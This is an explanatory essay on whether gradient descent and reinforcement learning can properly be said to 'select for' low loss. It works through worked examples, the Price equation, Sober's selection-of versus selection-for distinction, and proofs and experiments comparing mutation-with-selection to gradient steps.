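# Does machine-learning training "select for" low loss? Selection, search and optimisation as descriptions of gradient descent and reinforcement learning

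## What a training step does

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their rules. Engineers write a template full of adjustable numbers, collect examples of a task, and have a computer adjust the numbers until the program does well on the examples. This adjustment is called training. Engineers make most of today's prominent AI systems this way, including image classifiers and chatbots, and nearly all of that training uses some form of a procedure called gradient descent.

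Researchers who worry about where training might lead often say that it "selects for" low error or high reward. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Ajeya Cotra deliberately uses words like "search", "find" and "select" instead of "learn" and "teach", because she thinks training is more like natural selection than like a person learning. She adds that whether this is true is largely an empirical question. Part of the answer depends on what the computer does at each training step.

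### Model, loss and gradient

A model is a function whose output depends on its input and on a list of numbers called parameters. A simple example is the straight line y = ax + b, which might predict ice cream sales from the temperature. It has two parameters, a and b, and each pair of values gives a different model. A neural network has many more parameters. It computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple function to each sum (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums. The weights are the parameters, and the largest networks had hundreds of billions of them when Cotra wrote in 2021.

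The loss is a number that scores the model's errors on the training data, and lower is better. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write it as an average over n training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Here w is the list of parameters, h(x; w) is the model's output for input x, y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between the two. For a straight line, the usual penalty is the squared error. For a language model, the penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

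For any one parameter it is possible to calculate how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and the others stayed put. The list of all these rates is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step goes the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that engineers choose to scale each step. For example, a linear model y = ax + b might start with a = 1 and b = 0 and train on one example, x = 2 and y = 5. The model predicts 2, so the squared error is 9. The gradient is −12 for a and −6 for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, a becomes 1.12 and b becomes 0.06, the prediction rises to 2.30, and the loss falls to 7.29. Both parameters change at once, each in proportion to its effect on the loss. In a neural network, the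 backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all the parameters together by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer to the first.

Running through all the data for every step would be wasteful, so in practice each step uses a sample, called the batch, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Sampling makes the steps noisy. Bottou and colleagues point out that the direction computed from a sample need not be downhill for the full loss at every step, only on average. They borrow an illustration in which every example has its own parabola, with lowest points scattered between −1 and 1. A parameter far to the left of all these points moves right whichever example the computer draws. Once the parameter is among them, some examples move it left and others move it right, so a step may go the wrong way.

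The settings that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) show the scale of a current run. Each batch held 100.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) out of a total of 45 trillion, which comes to about 447,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for more than half the run, and then fell to a tenth of that. Large runs like this one seldom use the plain formula. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company updated most parameters with a method called Muon and the rest with one called AdamW. Both methods rescale running averages of recent gradients, so the update no longer exactly follows the steepest slope at the current point, but each step still changes the parameters by a single calculated update.

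The formula for plain gradient descent uses only the current parameters, the learning rate, and the slope of the loss at those parameters. At each step, the computer turns one model into another without building a set of rival models and comparing their scores. The calculation doesn't use the lowest achievable loss, or even the current loss. Adding 1,000 to the loss at every point would leave all the slopes, and therefore every step, unchanged.

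A training step also has no acceptance test, so the computer keeps the new parameters whether the loss went down or up. The loss can go up even without sampling noise, because the slope is exact only at the point where it was computed and a step covers some distance. Lecture slides from ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research network in information technology, show an example from an image-recognition network trained at a learning rate of 0.02. In classical theory, such a run is safe while the curvature of the loss surface stays below 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 100 here. Training carried the network past that limit, and the training loss rose.

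Cotra calls gradient descent a shortcut to "trying" every possible small tweak at once, and notes that the tries are implicit. This describes the result fairly, since for a small enough step, no other step of the same length would lower the loss more. But "trying" needs its quotation marks because the computer doesn't score any of those tweaks.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the training signal comes from the results of the model's own outputs. The model is now a policy, which gives a probability to every available action in each situation. The computer draws an action according to those probabilities, and the action receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as a human rater's approval or whether a piece of code ran. The update then makes that action more likely or less likely in similar situations. In the simplest version, the policy gradient, the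 change in the parameters is the product of the learning rate, the reward minus an average reward, and the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. Suppose a policy gives even odds to two replies, and the average reward is 0.5. The reply that is drawn becomes a little more likely if its reward is 1 and less likely if its reward is 0. The other reply's probability shifts only because the two must add up to one. Here too there is one policy before the step and one after. The computer samples and scores actions, but it does not compare whole policies and choose the best.

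### A loss with two valleys

How much this matters is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, x, and the loss

$$L(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3x + 0.31$$

Its graph has two valleys separated by a ridge near x = 0.075. The lowest point of the left valley is near x = −1.04, where the loss is about 0.005, and the lowest point of the right valley is near x = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.60. Both points are local optima, meaning that no nearby point has a lower loss, but only the left one is the global optimum, the point with the lowest loss anywhere.

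Start at x = 0.5 and take gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.05:

| Step | x | Slope at x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.20 | 1.023 |
| 1 | 0.560 | −1.24 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.793 | −0.88 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.932 | −0.19 | 0.607 |
| 20 | 0.960 | about 0 | 0.604 |

The slope is negative, so the parameter moves right. The moves shrink as the valley floor flattens, although the learning rate stays the same, and by the twentieth step they are almost zero. A far better value lies two units to the left, but it doesn't affect the path, which depends only on slopes to the right of the ridge. With small steps, the parameter ends near 0.96 from any starting point to the right of the ridge and near −1.04 from any starting point to the left. Each of these two sets of starting points is a basin.

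A bigger learning rate does not fix this. At 0.5, the first step moves x to 1.1, where the loss is 0.68, and the second moves it back to 0.49, where the loss is 1.04, higher than at the start. The curvature at the bottom of the right-hand valley is about 7.1, so by the rule in the ELLIIT slides, gradient descent cannot settle there with a learning rate above about 0.28.

A different procedure is to compute the loss at 41 evenly spaced points from −2 to 2 and keep the point with the lowest loss. That point is x = −1, where the loss is 0.01. This procedure uses no slopes, and its result doesn't depend on a starting point. It is candidate selection in the plainest sense, because it generates options, scores them and keeps the best.

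The two procedures can also be combined. *Local Search for Optimization*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, suggests using random restarts when a loss has several local minima, which means descending from many starting points and keeping the best result. According to the book, even this cannot guarantee finding the global optimum unless the search covers the whole space.

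### Why one dimension is a poor guide

With only one parameter, a ridge in the loss blocks the only way across. A large network has billions of directions to move in, and a point that is a minimum along some of them may slope down along others. If the gradient is zero at such a point, it is a saddle point. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the usual heuristic that a true local minimum has to curve upwards in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions grows. The chapter also notes that the noise in SGD can knock parameters out of a shallow minimum.

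Some theory supports the heuristic. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes early work that compared the loss surfaces of deep networks with the energy surfaces of disordered magnets and suggested that, in high enough dimensions, saddle points dominate and poor local minima become exponentially rare. The review also covers mode connectivity, in which a curved path of low loss can connect two trained solutions even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier of high loss. This can't happen in the one-parameter example, because the only path between two solutions there is the straight line.

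*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows that bad local minima can exist even in high dimensions, and that they can attract SGD. It studies two-layer networks whose task is to imitate another network of the same kind, so a perfect solution exists. Giving the network more units than it needs makes the global minima easier to reach and makes training less likely to end in a bad local minimum. A drawing with one or two valleys therefore can't show how often a large production network gets stuck.

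The line also makes the other procedure look as if it needs less computation than it does. Forty-one points are enough to cover one parameter, but the same spacing over ten parameters needs 41 to the tenth power, which is more than ten million billion points. The procedure would be impossible to carry out with a billion parameters.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Guess & Check, a procedure that draws all the weights at random, tests them on the training data, and repeats until a draw fits. It tests both on matrix factorisation, in which the model is a product of several matrices and the task is to recover a hidden matrix with a simple structure from a few measurements. Both procedures produce models with low training loss, but those models can perform differently on data outside the training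 set. As the model got wider, Guess & Check did worse on that data, until it was no better than a single random draw that ignored the training data. Under narrower assumptions, it improved as the model got deeper, approaching perfect performance in the limit. Gradient descent did well throughout the accompanying experiments.

So a low final loss does not settle which model training will produce; the route can matter too. "Training selects for low loss" may be harmless shorthand for several hundred thousand gradient steps, each starting where the last one ended. But the phrase is also a good literal description of Guess & Check, and of picking the best of 41 points, so it may lead people who are reasoning about gradient steps to think of choosing among candidates instead.

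## Selection: choosing among candidates, differential survival, and "selection for"

"Select" originally meant to pick some things out of a larger set because they were better, as a person does when sorting apples. Darwin gave the word another meaning, since in natural selection nobody does the picking, and offspring are new animals rather than a subset of their parents. In his posthumous essay *The Nature of Selection*, Price (1995) compared these two meanings and looked for what they share.

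Someone who says that training selects for low loss could mean either of these, or only that training is more likely to produce a model with low loss than one with high loss. Each claim is true under different conditions, and gradient descent meets some of those conditions better than others.

### Choosing among candidates

Candidate selection has the strictest conditions. There must be several options, and their scores must determine which one is kept. The procedure that kept the best of 41 points meets these conditions, and so does best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps one.

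Abram Demski's online essay *Selection vs Control* contrasts selection with control. A selector can try any option in its search space and get a score for it. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. A controller gets a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its course as it flies but can't go back to test another route. Each adjustment affects what the missile can do next. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates selection with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back, so that the user can find the target by visiting places.

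The difference affects how we can measure success. A selector chooses from an explicit set of options, so we can compare its result with a random draw from that set. A controller's alternatives are all hypothetical, so someone has to decide which ones to count.

Demski puts stochastic gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side, even though its feedback is imperfect, because people run it for the final model and don't mind if it takes millions of steps to do anything interesting. He also considers the worry that local search looks only at small changes to the current option. He answers that the other options remain available and the procedure just considers a shorter list, as if a controller were steering the search from inside.

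Part of this description fits. A given set of parameters has the same loss whichever path led to it, and usually only the final model matters. But a gradient step doesn't go through even the shorter list. In the two-valley example, the bottom of the left-hand valley is "available" to a run on the right only in the sense that someone could compute the loss there. The slope steers the run along one path, much as heat steers the missile.

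Demski offers selection and control as loose clusters and says he is still somewhat confused about them. He suggests that the distinction may be more useful for classifying ways of analysing a system than for classifying systems. On that view, training can be described as either, but control better describes the individual steps.

### Differential retention

Natural selection works without anyone scoring candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Darwin's process requires a population whose members vary, offspring that inherit some of the variation, and a struggle for existence that favours some variants over others. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's more general list of variation, heredity, and differences in fitness (an organism's ability to survive and reproduce).

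Luque illustrates the list with an animation of blue and red balls. Every blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and every red ball adds one, so one ball of each colour becomes 243 blue balls and 32 red ones by the sixth generation. The blue share rises from 50% to 88%, although no ball dies. This kind of selection needs a population in which some variants leave more copies than others, but it doesn't need any variant to be rejected.

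Price found an equation that separates this effect from other sources of change. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the value of a trait in one individual, and the bar marks the population average. Fitness, w, is the individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance is positive when individuals with high trait values tend to leave more offspring. The other term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

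For example, suppose a population has four members:

| Parent | Trait θ | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

The average trait value is 2.5. If the offspring are exact copies, their values are 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the average rises to 3.25. The covariance accounts for the whole increase of 0.75. If every offspring is instead 0.2 smaller than its parent, the covariance is still 0.75, but the other term is −0.2, so the average rises by only 0.55.

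Plain gradient descent fits into this equation as a population of one, in which each model has a single altered successor. Trait values and fitness don't vary, so the covariance is zero and, by this accounting, gradient descent involves no differential retention of models. In the two-valley example, the first step moved x from 0.500 to 0.560, and all of that change belongs to the term for differences between parent and offspring.

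Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a similar distinction within biology. Animals in one generation go through billions of learning steps during their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Differential reproduction then slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. A gradient step changes an existing individual, so it is more like the animals' learning than like differential reproduction.

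Frank sees more unity between selection and gradient descent. He rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by a measure of spread. In the population of four, the slope of fitness against the trait is 0.6 and the variance of the trait is 1.25, so their product is the covariance, 0.75. With several traits, the slope becomes a list of slopes, and the variance becomes a matrix of variances and covariances. A gradient step has the same form, with the gradient as the list of slopes and the learning rate in place of the matrix. To connect the two, Frank lets the population shrink towards a single point. The slopes become gradients, but the variances shrink to zero, so another quantity has to replace them.

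This substitution affects whether the word "selection" fits. A population can't respond to selection on a trait in which its members don't differ, however useful a change would be. Gradient descent moves every parameter that has a nonzero slope, because engineers choose the multiplier that variation supplies in a population. Frank says that his law is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. Gradient descent does share the formula, but that doesn't give it a population. Frank also calls SGD a "quasi-population" method because it averages gradients over a batch of examples, but those gradients all belong to the same model.

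Reinforcement learning has something closer to a population, made up of actions. Price allows the "amounts" that selection changes to be probabilities. Suppose a policy gives two replies, with rewards of 1 and 0, a probability of 50% each, and an update shifts the probabilities to 60% and 40%. The replies then have fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, and the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance of fitness and reward. The replies vary, their probabilities carry over from one update to the next, and the better reply becomes more probable. There is still only one policy, so differential retention applies to the replies and not to whole policies.

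### Low loss as the likelier result

The weaker, statistical claim requires only that training involve some chance, such as random starting parameters or a random order of examples, and that the resulting models tend to have low loss. It doesn't describe how training works.

Gradient descent passes this test in the two-valley example. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2, training with small steps reduces the average loss from about 1.84 to about 0.29. But about 48% of the runs end in the right-hand valley, where the loss is more than a hundred times as high as at the bottom of the left-hand one. The position of the ridge determines this split, so making the left-hand valley much deeper without moving the ridge would not increase the number of runs that end there.

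Training can make low loss more likely without favouring the lowest loss over a higher one in proportion to the difference. A reader could easily take "selects for low loss" to mean that it does both.

Price's general definition of selection is broad enough to cover the weak claim. He says that selection on a set produces a corresponding set in which the amount of each item is non-randomly related to some property. He deliberately leaves out preference and intention, and he excludes random choice. One of his examples is taking one book from a bookcase, which he describes as a set of packages that are all empty except one. He also accepts sets that exist only as mathematical constructs. One could therefore treat all possible parameter settings as the original set and the trained model as the one full package.

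This reading is so broad that it covers almost any method that works. When fitting a straight line with squared error, a standard formula gives the parameters with the lowest loss directly. The result is related to loss as strongly as possible, yet the computer has tried no alternatives and nothing has reproduced. If that counts as selection, saying that training selects for low loss adds little to saying that training usually lowers the loss.

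### Selection of and selection for

Even where selection clearly happens, a trait can become common without helping its bearers get selected. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with his son's toy, which Luque describes as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. The balls inside come in several sizes, and the smallest ones all happen to be green. After some shaking, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, so every ball there is green.

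Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. Repainting a ball would not change whether it fell through. The blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes Sober on a version of the example with black balls: "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." In a similar example from Price, a prospector who picks rocks by their visible gold will also collect silver if the two metals occur together, even if the silver is so hard to recognise that it doesn't affect the choice.

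Luque also reports an objection from Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argue that what a device sorts for depends on what its user wants. A person sifting flour wants the part that falls through, while a person panning for gold wants the part that stays behind. Sober replied that the toy sorts by size, not colour, whatever its user wants. He added that natural selection has a definite direction, because it favours traits that help survival and reproduction. The minus sign in the update formula gives training a definite direction too. The engineers' intentions may explain why they chose a particular loss, but once they have chosen it, a parameter's effect on the loss doesn't depend on those intentions.

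The straight line y = ax + b shows how a property can accompany low loss without causing it. Suppose training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, with the single example x = 2, y = 5. Each step changes a by twice as much as b, so training approaches a = 2.2 and b = 0.6, where the loss is zero. This line predicts 22.6 at x = 10. The line with a = 2.5 and b = 0 also has zero loss but predicts 25, because the loss depends only on the error at x = 2. The prediction of 22.6 results from the starting point and the update formula. It appears in every successful run from that start but does not help lower the loss.

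A network could acquire an ability in the same way. Suppose it learns arithmetic from questions in English, and the same weights also make it better at arithmetic in French. If the training data contain no French, the French ability doesn't lower the loss. A parameter that affected only the French answers would have a slope of zero, so plain gradient descent wouldn't change it. The French ability can improve only through parameters that also affect the English answers. Someone who tested the finished network would find both abilities alongside a low loss, and would need to change one without the other to learn which one lowered it.

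This use of Sober's distinction doesn't require a population, because it is about which effects on the loss produced an update. Sober also distinguishes "variational" from "developmental" explanations, and that distinction counts against calling such an update "selection". In an example that Luque retells, a class admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule gives a variational explanation of why everybody in the class reads at that level. It doesn't explain how Sam, one of the children, learned to read. That requires a developmental explanation, which cites events in his personal history, such as his father's help with his first reading.

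Sober also argued that natural selection can't, even in principle, explain why an individual organism has its traits instead of different ones. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) argues that one prominent critic, Bence Nanay, talks past Sober's position, while Luque finds a different criticism by Jonathan Birch very convincing. But even if Birch is right about organisms, a trained network's history is developmental. The network starts with random weights, and the same network later does arithmetic because a long series of updates changed those weights. In this respect it is more like Sam than like the class, although Cotra prefers "select" to "teach" for describing training.

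### Can steps compete?

In an online discussion about optimisers that select and those that predict, one reader questioned whether gradient descent selects. In the usual examples of selection, the members of a population vary, some drop out, the remainder have more of some quality, and the cycle repeats. Gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition.

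The lack of rejection matters least of these points, since Luque's blue balls take over without any red ball disappearing. The lack of a pool matters more, because candidate selection needs options to compare and differential retention needs variants that can do better or worse than each other.

Oliver Sourbut replied that gradient descent and natural selection are the same if seen loosely enough. Both work locally, with little or no foresight, in a space with very many dimensions. Gradient descent could be seen as selecting among all possible small steps by how much each would lower the loss, as predicted from the local slope. The practical differences would then lie in how each process generates changes and decides which to keep. Sourbut has also written a proof that, according to *Genes did misalignment first*, gives conditions under which the two processes are equivalent.

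His reply is right about the outcome of a very small step. A computer that tried every direction and kept the best would end up in the same place as gradient descent, which is also why Cotra can describe a step as "trying" every small tweak. Describing steps as competing also rightly keeps the emphasis on models close to the current one.

But "competing" is a loose description, as "trying" is, because the computer never scores the steps it doesn't take. If that counts as selection, a ball rolling downhill also selects among directions, and so does a heat-seeking missile. Demski's distinction is a problem for the reply, since he treats a set of merely hypothetical alternatives as a mark of control, and Sourbut's pool of steps is such a set.

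The comparison also fails when the steps are large. In the two-valley example, the step from 1.1 at a learning rate of 0.5 overshot to 0.49 and raised the loss. Choosing the move with the lowest loss from all moves up to that length would have put x near 0.96, at the bottom of the valley.

Even with tiny steps, the imagined alternatives to each update are all short moves from the current parameters. If these count as a pool of candidates, each update selects a downhill direction. That doesn't mean training selects the model with the lowest loss, because models far from the current one are never in the pool.

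## How far mutation with selection matches a gradient step

Gradient steps compete only in a loose sense, but Sourbut's proof is about a process with literal competition. A parent produces a mutated copy, and whichever of the two survives becomes the next parent. Sourbut showed that the average movement in this process is in the same direction as a gradient step. A short calculation also gives the size of that average movement and how far a single generation can stray from it.

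### The expected step

The parent's genome x is treated as a list of numbers, and its fitness f(x) is a score where higher is better. For the comparison with training, f is minus the loss. The copy has the genome x + m, where m is a list of independent random changes, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The copy replaces the parent with probability σ(f(x + m) − f(x)). The survival function σ rises with the copy's advantage, and σ(0) is one half, so a copy as fit as its parent replaces it half the time. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope at zero is 1/4.

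If the mutation is tiny, the copy's advantage is close to m·∇f, which is each change multiplied by the slope in that direction, all added up. The survival function is also close to a straight line near zero, so

$$\sigma\big(f(x+m) - f(x)\big) \approx \sigma(0) + \sigma'(0)\,(m \cdot \nabla f)$$

The genome moves by m if the copy survives and by nothing if it doesn't. The average movement is therefore

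$$\mathrm{E}[\text{step}] \approx \sigma(0)\,\mathrm{E}[m] + \sigma'(0)\,\mathrm{E}[m\,(m \cdot \nabla f)] = s^2\,\sigma'(0)\,\nabla f$$

The term with σ(0) vanishes because the mutations average zero. In the other term, the product of two different changes also averages zero, while the square of each change averages s². This leaves the gradient times a single number, s²σ′(0), which acts as the learning rate.

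Sourbut's own version counts a step only when a mutant wins, which doubles the expected step because about half the mutants lose. He also derives the direction from symmetry instead of a linear approximation. Each tiny mutation that leans to one side of the gradient has an equally likely counterpart that leans just as far to the other side and has the same effect on fitness, so the sideways parts cancel.

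Suppose the genome has two numbers, the gradient is (2, 1), s is 0.1 and survival is logistic. The formula gives an expected step of 0.01 × 1/4 × (2, 1), or (0.005, 0.0025). To check this by hand, allow only four mutations, all equally likely:

| Mutation | Change in fitness | Chance that the copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1) | +0.3 | 57.4% |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | +0.1 | 52.5% |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | −0.1 | 47.5% |
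| (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | 42.6% |

Multiplying each mutation by its chance of survival and averaging the four gives (0.00497, 0.00247), almost exactly what the formula predicts.

No single generation moves like this, though. The genome either stays where it is or jumps by 0.1 in both coordinates, and the worst of the four mutations still wins more than 40% of the time. The standard deviation of one generation's movement is about 0.07 per coordinate, which is 14 times the expected step in the first coordinate and 28 times that in the second. If the gradient stayed the same, it would take 200 generations for the expected movement in the first coordinate to equal the accumulated standard deviation, with both at about 1.

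Making the mutations smaller doesn't make the path less noisy. With s = 0.01, the scatter in each generation is ten times smaller, but the expected step is a hundred times smaller. The genome then needs 20,000 generations to move one unit, by which time the scatter is again about 1. Smaller mutations make the straight-line approximation more accurate, but only a steeper survival function reduces the noise. In SGD, a smaller learning rate does reduce the noise over a given distance. Dividing the learning rate by 100 divides both the expected step and the sampling noise in each step by 100. The noise partly averages out over the extra steps, so the scatter over the same distance is ten times smaller.

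### The cost of more parameters

Mutations point in random directions, and in a long genome most directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient. Suppose every mutation has the same total length r, however many numbers, d, the genome contains. The squared length is the sum of d squared changes, so each of them averages r²/d. Putting this in place of s² gives

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{step}] \approx \frac{r^2}{d}\,\sigma'(0)\,\nabla f$$

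For a gradient of a given length, doubling the number of parameters halves the expected step.

In the example, r² is 0.02 and the expected gain in fitness is 0.0125 per generation. With a billion parameters and a gradient of the same length, the expected gain would be about 25 trillionths. A gradient step of length r would gain about 0.32 in both cases, because it goes straight up the slope. So although the two processes move in the same average direction, their gains can differ greatly in practice.

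### What the proof assumes

Sourbut lists six simplifying assumptions and says that none of them is wholly true of real natural selection.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way | The slope shifts as the environment and the rest of the population change |
| The genome is a fixed number of continuous values | There is no gradient, only differences between separate genomes |
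| Mutations are equally likely in all directions | The expected step leans towards directions in which mutations vary more |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Curvature, and even distant parts of the fitness surface, affect survival |
| One parent and one mutant compete at a time | Several mutants compete at once, which the calculation doesn't cover |
| Offspring inherit from a single parent | Mutations from different lineages end up in one genome |

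The expected step can change direction when mutations are larger in one coordinate than in another. If mutations in the second coordinate have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expected step becomes (0.005, 0.01), which points mostly along the second coordinate even though the first has twice the slope. The step has no component along a coordinate that does not mutate.

A large mutation can cross a ridge in the loss that a gradient step would move away from. In the two-valley example, the downhill direction at x = 0.5 leads away from the ridge, but a mutation of −1.5 would carry x over it to −1, where the loss is 0.01 instead of 1.02. Logistic survival would give that mutant a 73% chance of winning.

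Sourbut relaxes the last two assumptions in part. The same argument works in a larger population if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next arrives. The probability of survival is then replaced by the probability of spreading to the whole population. He also sketches a version in which many mutations circulate at once and individuals exchange genes. If the mutations are tiny, one hardly changes the effect of another, so each mutation that spreads contributes a step that is, in expectation, along the gradient, and the sum of these steps is too. This version requires all parts of the population to mix eventually, so the population can never split into two species. It also still requires a fixed fitness function. Without one, a population can settle into a lasting mixture of types, as with the ratio of males to females, and there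 is then no single genome moving along a fitness gradient.

### The dispute over "equivalent"

Sourbut called the result a mathematical equivalence between natural selection, under these assumptions, and a form of stochastic gradient descent. *Genes did misalignment first* describes it more strongly, as giving conditions under which the same inputs lead to the same outputs. The proof doesn't support this stronger claim, because two runs of the mutation process from the same parent can differ after one generation, and neither will usually match the gradient step.

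The blogger nostalgebraist objected even to Sourbut's own wording. People normally take "equivalent" to mean exactly the same under the stated conditions, so they can use the result anywhere without checking the details. Nostalgebraist argued that the proof falls short of that standard in several ways.

One difference is that the noise in SGD comes from sampling the data, which gives it a structure. Suppose the data contain two examples, with gradients of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for a certain pair of parameters. If each batch holds one example, SGD always moves both parameters in the same direction. Mutation is equally likely to produce any of the four combinations of up and down, and selection doesn't change this because the average gradient is zero.

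Another objection concerns the size of the step. Sourbut requires only that the survival function never falls as the copy's advantage rises, which leaves open how the step depends on the length of the gradient. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that doesn't depend on the gradient, and nostalgebraist asked when the mutation process would do the same. The straight-line calculation shows that the expected step is proportional to the gradient if the survival function has a definite, nonzero slope at zero and the mutations keep the same tiny size. The step isn't proportional if the survival function is abrupt, so that any fitter copy always wins. The objection is therefore correct about the general claim but not about the logistic case.

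The agreement also holds only for infinitesimal steps, whereas SGD is useful in practice partly because it works with fairly large steps. And nostalgebraist doubted that the model resembled biology, since there is always exactly one successor and f is not a count of descendants. Sourbut answered that "fitness" in Darwin's day meant how well an organism suited its surroundings, and that his models with larger populations are closer to biology.

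The broadest objection is that the gradient was bound to appear. Mutations are symmetrical, so they favour no direction, and if they are also too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient can give the average step a direction. Almost any method that uses only scores or slopes would pass the same test, and the only exceptions nostalgebraist could think of were methods that calculate second derivatives. Yet engineers keep inventing new methods that use only scores or slopes, because the differences between them affect speed and results.

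Sourbut agreed that he had not matched the noise. He praised the example of linked parameters, but said that a less simplified model of evolution, with a varying environment, could produce linked changes too. He thought the differences in noise and step size were minor for the conclusions people usually want to draw. nostalgebraist replied that this depends on the conclusion, and that Sourbut hadn't named one.

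Sourbut later reviewed his own work and still endorsed it as the neatest explanation he knew of how the two processes relate under certain approximations. He now thought its discussion of the assumptions was the most valuable part. He said the result placed his models within the broad class of stochastic gradient methods, and conceded that "SGD" without qualification might mislead. He also thought specific evidence would easily override the analogy in predicting how a trained model will generalise.

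This settles most of the dispute. Sourbut is right that the average movement has a systematic direction, which is that of the gradient. But the proof covers only a single step. It doesn't show that two whole runs are equivalent, or how often a run will stray.

### Mutating small networks

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived a similar result and tested it on neural networks. Their procedure adds a small random number to each parameter of a single network and compares the loss before and after. It keeps any change that doesn't raise the loss. If the loss rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old parameters. The procedure needs no population, as Whitelam and colleagues point out, but it does need an acceptance test, which ordinary gradient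 descent lacks.

With mutations of standard deviation s, the expected step is −(βs²/2)∇L, where L is the loss. This agrees with the earlier formula, because β/2 is the average of the acceptance function's slopes on the two sides of zero. In the strictest version, the computer never accepts a rise in the loss, and the expected step becomes

$$-\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|}$$

Because the gradient is divided by its own length, the average movement is the same on a steep slope as on a gentle one, unlike in plain gradient descent. Extra parameters also slow progress less under strict selection. For mutations of a fixed total length, expected progress is now inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, it is still only about 1/80,000 of what a gradient step of that length would achieve.

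The main test trained a 90-parameter network to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave from 1,000 points. Whitelam and colleagues ran the strictest procedure 1,000 times from the same starting parameters and averaged each parameter over the runs. The averages followed the path of gradient descent with a normalised gradient, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters. Individual runs fluctuated around that path. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced.

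With a looser acceptance test (β = 1,000), individual runs were much noisier and looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still roughly matched it. Larger mutations also made the match worse. Above a certain mutation size, the network can still learn, but no longer as gradient descent does. Above a second, larger size, it can't learn in any practical amount of time.

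These experiments support the formula, but they compare mutation with gradient descent on the full loss, so they don't test whether mutation noise resembles the batch noise in SGD. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, also claims an equivalence in the limit.

Averaging over runs can also hide where individual runs end. Suppose half the runs in the two-valley example ended at −1.04 and half at 0.96. Their average position would be −0.04, close to the ridge, where the loss is about 1.3, but neither gradient descent nor any of the runs would end there. The average of many noisy paths follows the gradient path only while the runs stay close enough together for the slopes at their positions to be similar.

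### Evolution strategies in large language models

Evolution strategies are a related family of methods that researchers have recently applied to language models with billions of parameters. In each iteration, the computer makes N copies of the model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

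Here θ is the list of parameters, α is the learning rate and εᵢ is the noise in copy i, measured in standard deviations. Zᵢ is the copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The update moves the model towards copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

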